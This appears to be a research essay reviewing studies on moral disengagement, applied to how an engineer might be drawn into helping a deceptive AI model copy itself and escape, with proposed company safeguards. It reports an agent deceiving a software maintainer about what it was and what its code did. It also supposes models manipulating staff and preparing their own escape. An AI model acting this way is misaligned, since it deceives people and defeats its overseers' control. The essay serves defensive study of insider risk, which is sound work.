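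AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions suggested that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the situation was fictional.

The incident is evidence that an AI agent can seek a person's help when it needs that help to complete a task. But the agent didn't get anyone to help it knowingly, or even try to. It hid what it was and what the code did, so a maintainer who gave in would have been a victim of fraud and would have had nothing to excuse. The agent's tactics also depended on the maintainer not finding out the truth, whereas the engineer already knows that her model is deceptive and would need a reason to help it anyway.

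Still, the attempt failed because a person checked the code and rejected it. AISI acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on human vigilance. A maintainer who sympathized with the agent could have seen exactly what the code did and approved it anyway.

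## Whether disengagement comes before the act or after it

An excuse can help explain why the engineer copied the model only if she had it in mind beforehand. If she thought of it afterwards, it may have eased her conscience, but something else made her help. Bandura, like Sykes and Matza before him, thought excuses come first and make the harm possible. The meta-analyses can't show whether he was right, because excuses and bad behaviour would be correlated whichever came first.

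The order affects what an AI company should worry about. If excuses come first, the engineer's existing opinions about AI matter a lot, and so does anything the model tells her beforehand. If they mostly come later, she might do the model a favour out of politeness or haste, and only then start to believe it deserved her help.

### What each kind of study can show

A cross-sectional study measures everything once. In *How peer behavior shapes academic misconduct*, for example, students who thought misconduct was common accepted more excuses for it, those who accepted more excuses felt less shame, and those who felt less shame were more inclined to misconduct. These correlations don't show that the steps happened in that order. The students also reported an inclination, which is different from having cheated.

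A cross-lagged study measures both excuses and behaviour at least twice. If *D* is a person's disengagement score and *B* is how badly they behave, researchers estimate two equations (leaving out constants and random error):

*B*₂ = *a* × *B*₁ + *c* × *D*₁

*D*₂ = *d* × *D*₁ + *e* × *B*₁

Suppose two boys fight equally often in the autumn, but one accepts more excuses. If boys like him fight more than the others by the spring, *c* is positive. If boys who fight more in the autumn accept more excuses by the spring than boys who started out accepting just as many, *e* is positive. A positive *c* with an *e* of zero would suggest that excuses come first. It wouldn't prove this, because violent friends might teach a boy the excuses first and draw him into fights later.

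A within-person study compares the same person at different times, for example to see whether a boy becomes more aggressive over the same period in which he becomes more willing to accept excuses. This rules out explanations based on lasting differences between people, such as a harsh upbringing, but it doesn't show which change came first.

In the last two designs, researchers usually wait months between measurements, but people can think of an excuse in seconds. The questionnaires also measure people's general tendency to disengage, so they would miss an excuse that the engineer used only once, on the evening she copied the model.

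### Studies that followed young people

Ribeaud and Eisner (2015), in *The Nature of the Association Between Moral Neutralization and Aggression*, studied 1,032 adolescents at about age 11 and again at nearly 14. Readiness to accept excuses was strongly correlated with aggression, and adolescents who became readier to accept excuses also tended to become more aggressive. But after controlling for each adolescent's starting levels, neither predicted the other two years later. Ribeaud and Eisner concluded that the two depend closely on each other in the short term. For example, accepting excuses and fighting might each lead to the other within days, without either having a separate effect that is detectable two years later.

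Other studies have found effects over time. *A Longitudinal Examination of the Relations between Moral Disengagement and Antisocial Behavior* (Boardley, Matosic and Bruner, 2019) reviewed three earlier studies and surveyed 407 young Canadian athletes at the start, middle and end of a season. *Moral Disengagement Among Serious Juvenile Offenders* (Fagan, Shulman and colleagues, 2011) followed 1,169 teenage boys for three years, with interviews every six months, starting soon after courts in Phoenix and Philadelphia had dealt with them for serious crimes.

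The table shows how strongly excuses predicted later behaviour and how strongly behaviour predicted later excuses. A figure of .15 means that, among people who started at the same level on the second measure, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the first later scored .15 standard deviations higher on the second.

| Sample | From excuses to later behaviour | From behaviour to later excuses |
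|---|---|---|
| 1,032 adolescents | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Canadian athletes, acts against opponents | .15 | .04 |
| Canadian athletes, acts against teammates | None | None |
| Italians aged about 17 to 25 | .13 to .18 | Weak, and in only one of three periods |
| American children in fourth to sixth grade | .11 to .15 | Similar |
| Dutch adolescents | None | Positive, but only for boys |
| American juvenile offenders | Positive | Negative |

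The study of athletes by Boardley and colleagues is poor evidence for Bandura's view that excuses come before the act. They reported an effect of excuses on later fouls nearly four times the reverse effect, but the statistical model they accepted had set the two effects equal. The difference appeared only when they converted the results to standard deviations, because scores on the two questionnaires vary by different amounts. A model that allowed the effects to differ fitted no better.

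The acts against teammates were all verbal, such as abuse. Boardley and colleagues suggest that players may not need an excuse for these, because sport already tolerates them. If so, the engineer wouldn't need an excuse for a favour that everyone in her office regards as normal.

The data on juvenile offenders support Bandura's order more strongly. Boys who accepted more excuses at one interview tended to offend more by the next, relative to their earlier offending. This hardly changed when Fagan and colleagues controlled for callousness, which could have caused both the excuses and the offending. However, they estimated an effect of 1.14 standard deviations over six months, which is so much larger than in the other studies that their statistical method probably explains much of it. Disengagement was also only weakly related to the boys' arrest records.

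Boys who reported more offending went on to accept fewer excuses, the opposite of what we would expect if offending and excuses reinforced each other. Fagan and colleagues found this peculiar and were reluctant to draw strong conclusions from it.

Two studies of younger adolescents add some support for Bandura. Wang, Ryoo and colleagues (2016), in *Longitudinal Relationships between Bullying and Moral Disengagement among Adolescents*, followed 1,180 pupils in grades five to nine over three semesters and found that disengagement predicted bullying six months later. *Moral emotions and moral disengagement* reports that disengagement and aggression each predicted the other across four rounds of questions.

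So excuses predict later behaviour slightly more often than behaviour predicts later excuses, but most of the effects are small. Past behaviour predicts later behaviour much better. Among the athletes, earlier acts against opponents predicted later ones at about .65, compared with .15 for excuses. A company wondering whether the engineer would help the model again might learn more from what she had already done for it than from her opinions.

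The athletes' figures also suggest that any feedback between disengagement and fouls over a season would be weak. An athlete who committed one standard deviation more fouls at the start of the season would be .04 standard deviations more disengaged by the middle, which would add .006 standard deviations to the fouls by the end (.04 × .15). If disengagement and harmful acts do increase each other, they must do so faster than these studies can detect.

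### Experiments in which people wrote excuses

Experiments can get closer to cause and effect by giving some people an excuse and not others. Mulder and van Dijk (2020) ran three such experiments in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*. In the first, 373 people imagined a business trip on which four diners split a €40 bill. Half imagined claiming their own €10 from the company, and the others imagined claiming the full €40. Participants next wrote an argument either that claiming the full amount was acceptable or that it wasn't, whatever they personally thought. They then said how inclined they would be to overclaim for another dinner.

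In the second experiment, 150 students imagined that a cashier had given them €5 too much change and that they had either kept it or returned it. They then defended or criticised the decision to keep such money, and finally said whether they would go back to a greengrocer who had given them €10 too much.

People who wrote excuses were more willing to do wrong the second time than people who wrote objections. After an imagined wrong act, this difference was larger among people with a weak moral identity, for whom being a moral person was less central to how they saw themselves. Their difference was about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and about one point on a four-point scale in the second. For people with a strong moral identity, the differences could have been due to chance.

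In the third experiment, which used real lies, 109 business students each advised a stranger on which of ten ways to divide €50 would earn the stranger the most. Only the student knew the answer, and worse advice could earn the student more. The researchers paid out for one randomly chosen pair. The students then wrote excuses or objections and advised a second stranger.

In the first round, 85% lied. Of these, 68% told exactly the same lie in the second round, and the lies became slightly milder overall, if they changed at all. The 15% who had been honest were all honest again. Writing excuses had no overall effect. It seemed to encourage bigger lies among students with a weak moral identity, but this result could be due to chance.

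These experiments therefore offer some evidence that excuses help people continue, but little evidence that excuses lead people to do anything worse. None of the experiments had a group that wrote about something neutral, so the excuses may have had no effect and the objections may have held people back. The researchers also told people which side to argue, whereas the engineer would have to come up with her own excuses.

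Mulder and van Dijk think that people with a strong moral identity find their own excuses less convincing. This doesn't fit easily with Bandura's theory, which might lead one to expect such people to need excuses most, since they have the most guilt to avoid. However, a strong moral identity didn't make students more honest in the first round. An engineer who cares a lot about being good might still help the model the first time, but then have more trouble defending it to herself.

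In the first experiment, writing excuses also affected people who had imagined claiming only their own share. They had nothing to excuse, so the arguments must have worked as persuasion about the next dinner. Whether disengagement comes before or after the act is therefore less clear-cut than it sounds, because an excuse the engineer invents for yesterday's favour is already in her mind when she receives the model's next request.

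### Guilt after the act

People who disengage readily expect to feel less guilt, but three studies found that people more prone to disengage felt more guilt after treating colleagues badly, behaving unethically at work or cheating (Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023, *Do moral disengagers experience guilt following workplace misconduct?*). They also tended to be more emotionally exhausted and worse at ignoring distractions.

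One likely reason is that people who accept excuses more readily do more things to feel guilty about. In *But I Still Feel Guilt*, Kacmar, Carlson and colleagues studied 226 employees, each matched with a colleague and a spouse, using a similar model in which disengagement leads to misconduct and misconduct leads to guilt. An excuse may hold off guilt while someone acts but stop working afterward.

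In the fourth study by Ogunfowora and colleagues, people with a high propensity to disengage felt more guilt if they made few or no excuses immediately after the misconduct, but less guilt if they disengaged again. This suggests that the engineer might need one excuse to copy the model and another to feel less guilty afterwards.

Tillman, Gonzalez and colleagues (2018), in *A Multi-Functional View of Moral Disengagement*, tried to observe this sequence in 182 business students. Most of the students read a scenario in which a drunk friend, Pat, phoned them for a lift and they told Pat to drive home slowly instead. They then explained why they had refused, and most of their reasons presented the refusal as acceptable, such as needing sleep before an exam. Each student next read that the police had arrested Pat, that Pat had hit a telephone pole, or that Pat had hit a family's minivan and a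 baby would probably die. They rated their guilt and shame, and then to what extent they would use various excuses with Pat.

Tillman and colleagues concluded that people disengage in order to act, feel bad when they learn the consequences, and disengage again to cope. But the students gave even their first excuses after reading that they had refused, so the study can't show that those excuses made the refusal possible. A comparison group, whose members read that they had driven Pat home, didn't answer the questions about later excuses. Those questions were also about what students would tell Pat, and someone may make excuses to a friend without believing them.

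Boardley and colleagues point out that people who know the consequences of an act in advance have probably excused them already, and need new excuses only if they learn of something worse. The engineer might feel comfortable for weeks after copying the model, then need a new excuse when she reads that it has emptied somebody's bank account.

### A loop of small acts and excuses

These findings suggest a loop in which a small act causes guilt, the guilt prompts an excuse, and the excuse makes a larger act easier. The evidence for some links is much better than for others.

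| Link | What the engineer might do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A small wrong act causes guilt | She leaves the model's access open overnight and feels uneasy | Fairly good, from workplace studies, one of which measured actual cheating |
| Guilt prompts an excuse | She tells herself that it was only one night | Weak, from an imagined refusal to help a drunk friend |
| The excuse reduces the guilt | She stops feeling uneasy | One study of people after misconduct |
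| The excuse makes it easier to repeat the act | She leaves the access open again | Some, mainly for people with a weak moral identity |
| The next act is worse | She copies the model to a private server | Very little, since most of the students who lied told the same lie again |

Nobody seems to have followed the same people through the whole loop, and none of the evidence comes from people helping an AI.

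People can also escalate without making excuses for themselves. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Freedman and Fraser asked householders to put up a large, ugly road-safety sign. About three-quarters of those who had earlier agreed to display a small one said yes, compared with about a sixth of those who had received no earlier request. Displaying the small sign wasn't wrong, so the householders who agreed to it had no guilt to suppress. They may have come to see themselves as people who support such causes, and the engineer could likewise come to see herself as the model's friend.

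Either way, a first minor favour may matter more than the beliefs she held before it. She could do it without thinking much about AI, and afterwards she would have a reason to find the case for the model persuasive, because it would also excuse what she had done. By contrast, a colleague who has argued for years that AI should replace humanity may never have done anything for a deceptive model. This is a plausible guess, but no study compares the effect of a first favour with that of prior ideology. The favour might also just reveal who was already willing to help, as the students' first lies may have done.

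Doing one favour doesn't mean the engineer will do another. Mulder and van Dijk cite earlier research in which people with a strong moral identity tended to make up for a lie or a selfish choice by behaving better afterwards. Yan, Okimoto and Solnet (2024), in *Recovery and Recidivism*, propose that employees who do wrong to benefit their employer have mixed reactions, some of which lead them to repair the damage and others to do wrong again. The engineer might leave the access open one night, feel terrible and report herself in the morning.

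She might not know that the first favour was wrong. Suppose the model asks her to keep a server running for what sounds like a routine test, and she later discovers that it used the server to prepare its escape. She had nothing to excuse when she agreed, but now she has to either admit an embarrassing mistake or decide that it wasn't so bad. If she excuses it and keeps the server running, she goes from being deceived by the model to knowingly helping it.

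Her beliefs could change at the same point. If investigators later found that most of the people who had helped a misaligned AI were successionists, they couldn't conclude that successionism had led those people to help. They would need to know what the helpers believed before the first favour, preferably from something written at the time, because people who have spent months defending a decision may sincerely misremember why they made it.

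## Interventions that reduce moral disengagement and how long they last

If excuses make it easier for an engineer to help a misaligned AI, teaching her to see through them might stop her. Researchers have tried this with pupils, students and athletes. Most found that participants rejected excuses more firmly afterwards, but there is much less evidence that they behaved better.

### Naming and rebutting excuses

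The most direct method is to tell people what the excuses are and why they are bad. In an early experiment, McAlister (2001), in *Moral Disengagement*, surveyed 73 American university students about military action, then randomly assigned them a message that either encouraged moral disengagement or urged them to resist it. When the students answered the questions again immediately afterwards, each group's answers had shifted in the direction of its message. The groups also differed in their willingness to sign letters about their congressman's vote against bombing Yugoslavia.

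Signing a letter is an action, though a very easy one. But the messages may have worked simply as arguments about the war, and the experiment ended before anyone could see whether the change lasted.

*Reducing moral disengagement mechanisms* (Bustamante and Chaux, 2014) compared two teaching methods among 116 Colombian pupils (average age 14.6). One class had lessons based on critical thinking and "social regulation". Another had lessons based on persuasion and "behavioural journalism", which uses stories about real people as models. A third class was the control group. Only the first class became significantly less accepting of moral justifications and of excuses for stealing. This suggests that pupils benefit more from working out what is wrong with an excuse than from being told that it is wrong. But each method was tried in only one class, so a good teacher or an unusually sensible group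 of friends could explain the difference.

A much larger trial shows why researchers need to measure behaviour as well as excuses. In *The effectiveness of moral disengagement and social norms as anti-bullying components*, Tolmatcheff, Galand and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned nine Belgian schools, with 1,200 pupils aged 9 to 12, to one of three programmes of five weekly lessons. In the first, pupils read stories about bullying and looked for the bullies' excuses, which the teacher called "little lies" and then rebutted. The control group had lessons about the environment.

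Pupils who had studied the excuses accepted them less than the control group did, and those whose acceptance fell also reported less bullying. But the lessons seem to have had another effect as well. The total is again the direct effect plus the effect that works through excuses:

total = .22 + (−.46 × .33) ≈ .07

The lessons reduced bullying by about .15 through their effect on excuses but increased it by about .22 in other ways, so there is no sign that they reduced it overall. The increase is uncertain because it was statistically significant in one analysis but not in another. The researchers found the increase only in indirect bullying, such as gossip and exclusion, and suggest that some bullies rejected the lessons and switched to methods that were harder to notice. Similarly, an engineer who learned in a training course which excuses her company disapproved of might stop voicing them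 but still help a misaligned model.

The remaining schools taught pupils about social norms. Pupils answered anonymously whether they thought various kinds of bullying were OK and whether most of their classmates did, and then counted the answers. In the researchers' example, 12 of 20 pupils think their classmates approve of excluding someone, but only two approve of it. Reported bullying fell by .18 in these schools, although pupils' later answers did not show that they had changed their minds about what their classmates thought. The evidence for reduced bullying is therefore stronger for these lessons, which ignored excuses, than for the lessons that rebutted them.

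All these results depend on pupils' self-reports from that spring, soon after the lessons. Children who had just heard their teacher call the excuses lies would have known which answers the researchers hoped for.

### Anti-doping programmes

Trials in sport have followed people for longer. In *A moral intervention reduces doping likelihood in British and Greek athletes*, Kavussanu, Hurst and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 33 clubs, with 303 athletes, to one of two programmes of six one-hour sessions. In the moral programme, athletes heard how real dopers had justified doping, challenged those justifications, and discussed how doping harms other people. The educational programme covered the rules, drug testing, health risks and nutrition.

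The researchers asked athletes to imagine that they were out of form before an important competition and that a teammate had recommended a banned substance, with no chance of getting caught. They didn't measure doping itself, which is very hard to do. On a scale from 1 to 7, the athletes' stated likelihood of taking the substance fell by 0.65 points, or 0.46 standard deviations. Their acceptance of excuses for doping fell by 0.56 standard deviations, and they expected to feel more guilt if they doped. All three changes were still there six months later.

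However, the moral and educational programmes worked about equally well, and neither the athletes' moral identity nor their view of their team's attitudes changed. Kavussanu and colleagues had expected the moral programme to do better. They point out that the educational one included stories of athletes who had reported doping because it was the right thing to do, so it may have had a moral message too. Alternatively, six hours of attention to doping may have reduced the scores whatever the content, or athletes may have learned what to say.

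Among athletes who attended every session and completed every questionnaire, the moral programme reduced the stated likelihood of doping in Greece but not in Britain, and the educational programme reduced it in Britain but not in Greece. In each country, the group that improved had started with the higher scores. Unusually high scores tend to drift back towards the average without any intervention, which makes it harder to credit the content of the programmes for the improvement.

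The trial had no untreated group, so it couldn't rule this out. *A psychological intervention reduces doping likelihood in Italian athletes* (Kavussanu, Rubaltelli and colleagues, 2025) added one. Athletes in both programmes improved and untreated athletes didn't, which is good evidence that the programmes changed people's answers. Again, the psychological programme reduced the stated likelihood of doping no more than the educational one did. In an earlier trial, *A psychological intervention reduces doping likelihood in British and Greek athletes* (2021), both programmes reduced moral disengagement, but the psychological one increased expected guilt more.

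| Trial | People | Acceptance of excuses | Closest measure of behaviour | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAlister | 73 American students | Moved with the message | Willingness to sign a letter | Immediately |
| Bustamante and Chaux | 116 Colombian pupils | Fell with critical thinking | None reported | After the lessons |
| Tolmatcheff and colleagues | 1,200 Belgian pupils | Fell | Pupils' own reports of bullying | The same spring |
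| Kavussanu and colleagues, 2021 | 303 British and Greek athletes | Fell in both programmes | Likelihood of doping in an imagined situation | 6 months |
| *A psychological intervention reduces doping likelihood in British and Greek athletes* | 208 athletes | Fell in both programmes | Likelihood of doping | 2 months |
| Kavussanu and colleagues, 2025 | 121 Italian athletes | Fell in both programmes | Likelihood of doping | 2 months |

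No meta-analysis seems to cover programmes against moral disengagement in general. The nearest is *Effective Intervention Features of a Doping Prevention Program for Athletes* (Reynoso-Sánchez, Molgado-Sifuentes and colleagues, 2025), which pooled ten studies with 3,581 athletes. Anti-doping education had modest short-term effects on intentions and behaviour (0.29 and 0.27) and weaker ones later, while moral measures hardly changed (0.01). Programmes in which athletes only listened did worse. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper describes the 0.01 effect both as highly statistically significant and as no effect.

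A single session is probably not enough. Kavussanu and colleagues mention an evaluation of UK Athletics' one-off session, which was mostly about facts. The session reduced participants' stated likelihood of doping by 0.2 standard deviations, but the effect had disappeared three months later.

Moral training can also backfire. *Answering the call for values-based anti-doping education* describes an online course of moral dilemmas about doping that made athletes' attitudes to doping slightly more favourable. The course's designers argued that it had challenged athletes' stereotyped thinking about doping. That may have educational value, but it's a poor result for a programme meant to prevent doping.

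### Responsibility, consequences and victims

Few trials have tested the separate effects of making people feel more responsible, showing them the consequences of their acts and humanizing their victims. The athletes in the moral programme, for example, discussed harm to others but also honesty, excuses and team spirit, so the trial can't show which part mattered.

The better evidence comes from experiments that changed the situation rather than teaching participants. In the 1975 shock experiment and Milgram's studies, people were willing to do less harm when they alone were responsible, when they were physically close to the victims, or when they heard the victims praised. Unlike most of the school and sports trials, these studies measured behavior, but they didn't test whether the effects lasted or carried over to other settings.

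An employer may not need an intervention's effect to carry over. If a rule puts one named person in charge of each shutdown, that person is responsible for as long as the rule exists and doesn't have to remember a training course.

Humanizing victims would be harder at an AI company, because nobody knows who they would be. The company could describe an invented family, but staff might reasonably see this as manipulation.

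### Moral reminders and honesty pledges

Reducing moral disengagement would be much easier if people only needed a reminder of their standards. In 2008, Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that students who tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a paid puzzle task than students who recalled ten books. The Ten Commandments group claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles on average. This became one of the best-known results in research on dishonesty, and it seemed to fit Bandura's view that standards restrain people only when something activates them.

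When 25 laboratories repeated the experiment with 5,786 people, they did not find the effect. In the main analysis, published in 2018, among people who could cheat, those who had recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles on average than those who had recalled books (95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more). This removes one of the most popular pieces of evidence that a brief moral reminder works. It doesn't prove that moral standards never need activating, since many participants may not have cared about the commandments or connected them with puzzles.

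In 2012 Shu, Mazar and colleagues made a similar claim about signatures. They reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. In 2020 the same researchers, with others, reported that they could not replicate the effect. The journal retracted the original paper in 2021, after other researchers showed that someone had fabricated the data for its experiment with a car insurer.

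Honesty pledges may still reduce dishonesty. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played a tax game in which they could earn more by under-reporting their income. Ten of the oaths significantly improved compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no reliable effect, and neither experts nor the public could predict which oaths would work best.

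An AI company that wrote its own pledge would therefore have to test the wording. Participants also took the oath just before the game, whereas the engineer might have signed hers on her first day, three years before the model asked for help. She could reread it before each task that involves a withdrawn model, though people soon stop noticing text they see every day.

### Confidence in resisting temptation

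Some people may be better than others at not acting on their excuses. Moral self-efficacy is a person's confidence that they can behave according to their own standards. In *Withstanding Moral Disengagement* (2022), Paciello, Fida and colleagues distinguished confidence in resisting temptation from confidence in reflecting on past failures. They surveyed 1,308 Italian employees about misconduct such as pretending to be ill, then surveyed some of them again one and two months later.

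Employees who had misbehaved more accepted more excuses a month later, and those who accepted more excuses reported more misconduct a month after that. Both links were weaker among more confident employees.

| Link | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From misconduct to excuses, by confidence in reflecting on failures | .77 | .30 |
| From excuses to misconduct, by confidence in resisting temptation | .60 | .15 |

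Confidence in resisting temptation seems to matter more. Among people who had it, excuses did not reliably link earlier and later misconduct, even if they weren't confident about reflecting on their failures. If the engineer had this confidence, she might think "it was only one night" and still close the model's access the next evening.

But this was a survey rather than a trial, so people who say they can resist temptation may be people who have rarely given in to it. Differences in confidence explained only 0.7% of the variation in excuses and 5.1% of the variation in misconduct, and the researchers didn't control for how readily people had accepted excuses at the start.

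In the Italian anti-doping trial, athletes in both programmes became more confident than the untreated group that they could regulate their own behaviour, which is some evidence that training can raise a similar kind of confidence. Paciello and colleagues suggest role-playing realistic situations in which a character has both a temptation and a ready excuse, but they didn't test this. Training could also make people overconfident, so that an engineer who is sure no model could talk her into anything might be willing to spend longer talking to one.

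Respect for the law may also weaken the effect of moral disengagement. *How legal motivation buffers the effects of moral disengagement on school bullying* (He, Wang and Xu, 2025) surveyed 409 Chinese students. Moral disengagement was associated with bullying among students who cared little about learning, obeying and using the law (.55), but not among those who cared a lot (−.07). The students answered all the questions at one time, so this could mean only that law-abiding people don't bully, however morally disengaged they are.

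### What an AI company could try

Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these measures reduce moral disengagement in people who work with AI. Most of them have, at best, some support in other settings.

| Measure | Excuse it targets | Status | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named person answers for each shutdown | Displaced or diffused responsibility | Tested elsewhere | Weaker shocks from people who decided alone |
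| Requests and records describe acts plainly | Euphemism | Tested elsewhere | Plain translations weakened mild labels, but only in judgements of other people |
| Staff practise spotting excuses | All of them | Tested elsewhere | School and sports trials, mostly with questionnaires |
| Staff take a specific pledge before risky work | Any that depend on forgetting one's standards | Tested elsewhere | The online tax game |
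| Staff can raise concerns about an AI's treatment | Moral justification | Untested | None |

Named responsibility could go wrong if the named person sympathizes with the model, because that person would also have the best opportunity to help it. A second person should therefore have to confirm that the shutdown has happened. The company should also ban specific acts, such as copying a withdrawn model, and not just ask staff to be ethical. (In the delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues, specific prohibitions restrained AI models better than general appeals did, though people may differ.)

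Practice in spotting excuses should probably involve more discussion than lecturing. Anti-bullying programmes work less well from about the age of 13, and Tolmatcheff and colleagues suggest that this is because adolescents want independence from adult authority. Engineers are unlikely to defer to authority more than adolescents do. Each engineer could write the most convincing excuse they can for copying a withdrawn model, then swap with a colleague and argue against the colleague's excuse. But writing excuses might make some people more willing to act on them, as it seemed to do for people with a weak moral identity in Mulder and van Dijk's experiments, so the exercise should always end with the objections.

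A channel for raising concerns about an AI's treatment is the least tested idea, but it may be the most useful one for the engineer. Bandura thought that people who justify violence first decide that peaceful methods won't work. If she can ask someone with authority to store the model instead of deleting it, and gets a prompt and serious answer, she can no longer tell herself that secretly copying the model is the only way to protect it. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by promising to interview its models before retiring them and to record any preferences they express.

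Managers would have to take the channel for raising concerns seriously. If they ignored every concern, or treated anyone who raised one as a security risk, they would confirm that peaceful methods don't work. A deceptive model could also abuse the channel by persuading several employees to plead on its behalf. So whoever answers the concerns should be able to delay a deletion or order an independent welfare assessment, but not to keep the model running or extend its access.

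Companies could test whether such measures work much as they test staff with fake phishing emails. A company could train half its staff and, some months later, send everyone a request that appears to come from an AI system, then count how many people in each group comply and how many report it. If 5% of untrained staff would comply and training halved this, the company would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several companies might therefore have to run the trial together.

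Interventions should avoid teaching people that every request to help with a harmful project is a test. An engineer who assumed this might ignore a real request, or play along with it out of curiosity.

### Training people who believe in the cause

All these programmes assume that people already think the act is wrong. Most bullies know they shouldn't hurt others, so a teacher who exposes their excuse leaves them with no justification for breaking a standard they accept. A convert to a cause, or someone who sincerely believes that deleting a model is murder, may think the trainer has mislabelled their moral views as excuses.

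In 2004, during the Iraq war, McAlister and colleagues put a test of "war fever" on a website called PeaceTest. Visitors who rejected the excuses for war received congratulations, and those who accepted them received a warning that they were susceptible. About 6,000 people took the test, and just over 300 took a second one after reading arguments against the excuses. This smaller group became more resistant to the excuses, but they had chosen to stay, so they may not be representative of the other visitors. When pro-war blogs sent their readers to the site, the response was overwhelmingly hostile, and some supporters of the war tried to get McAlister dismissed from his university.

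These visitors had a reasonable objection, because the test counted reasons for military force as signs of moral disengagement. Dahl and Waltzer criticised the 2001 survey for doing this. A company that listed "the model might be suffering" as an example of an excuse would make the same mistake. That would annoy people with a reasonable concern and might discourage them from raising it openly.

The company would do better to discuss the belief itself with a committed believer. A colleague could accept that AI systems may matter morally, then ask why this one deserves trust or why storing it wouldn't be enough. This might change the believer's mind, but no trial shows how often it would. Training is also a weak defence against a first favour if people often act before they have thought of an excuse. In both cases, the company would have to rely on limiting what one person can do alone, such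 as by requiring two people to approve any copy of a withdrawn model.
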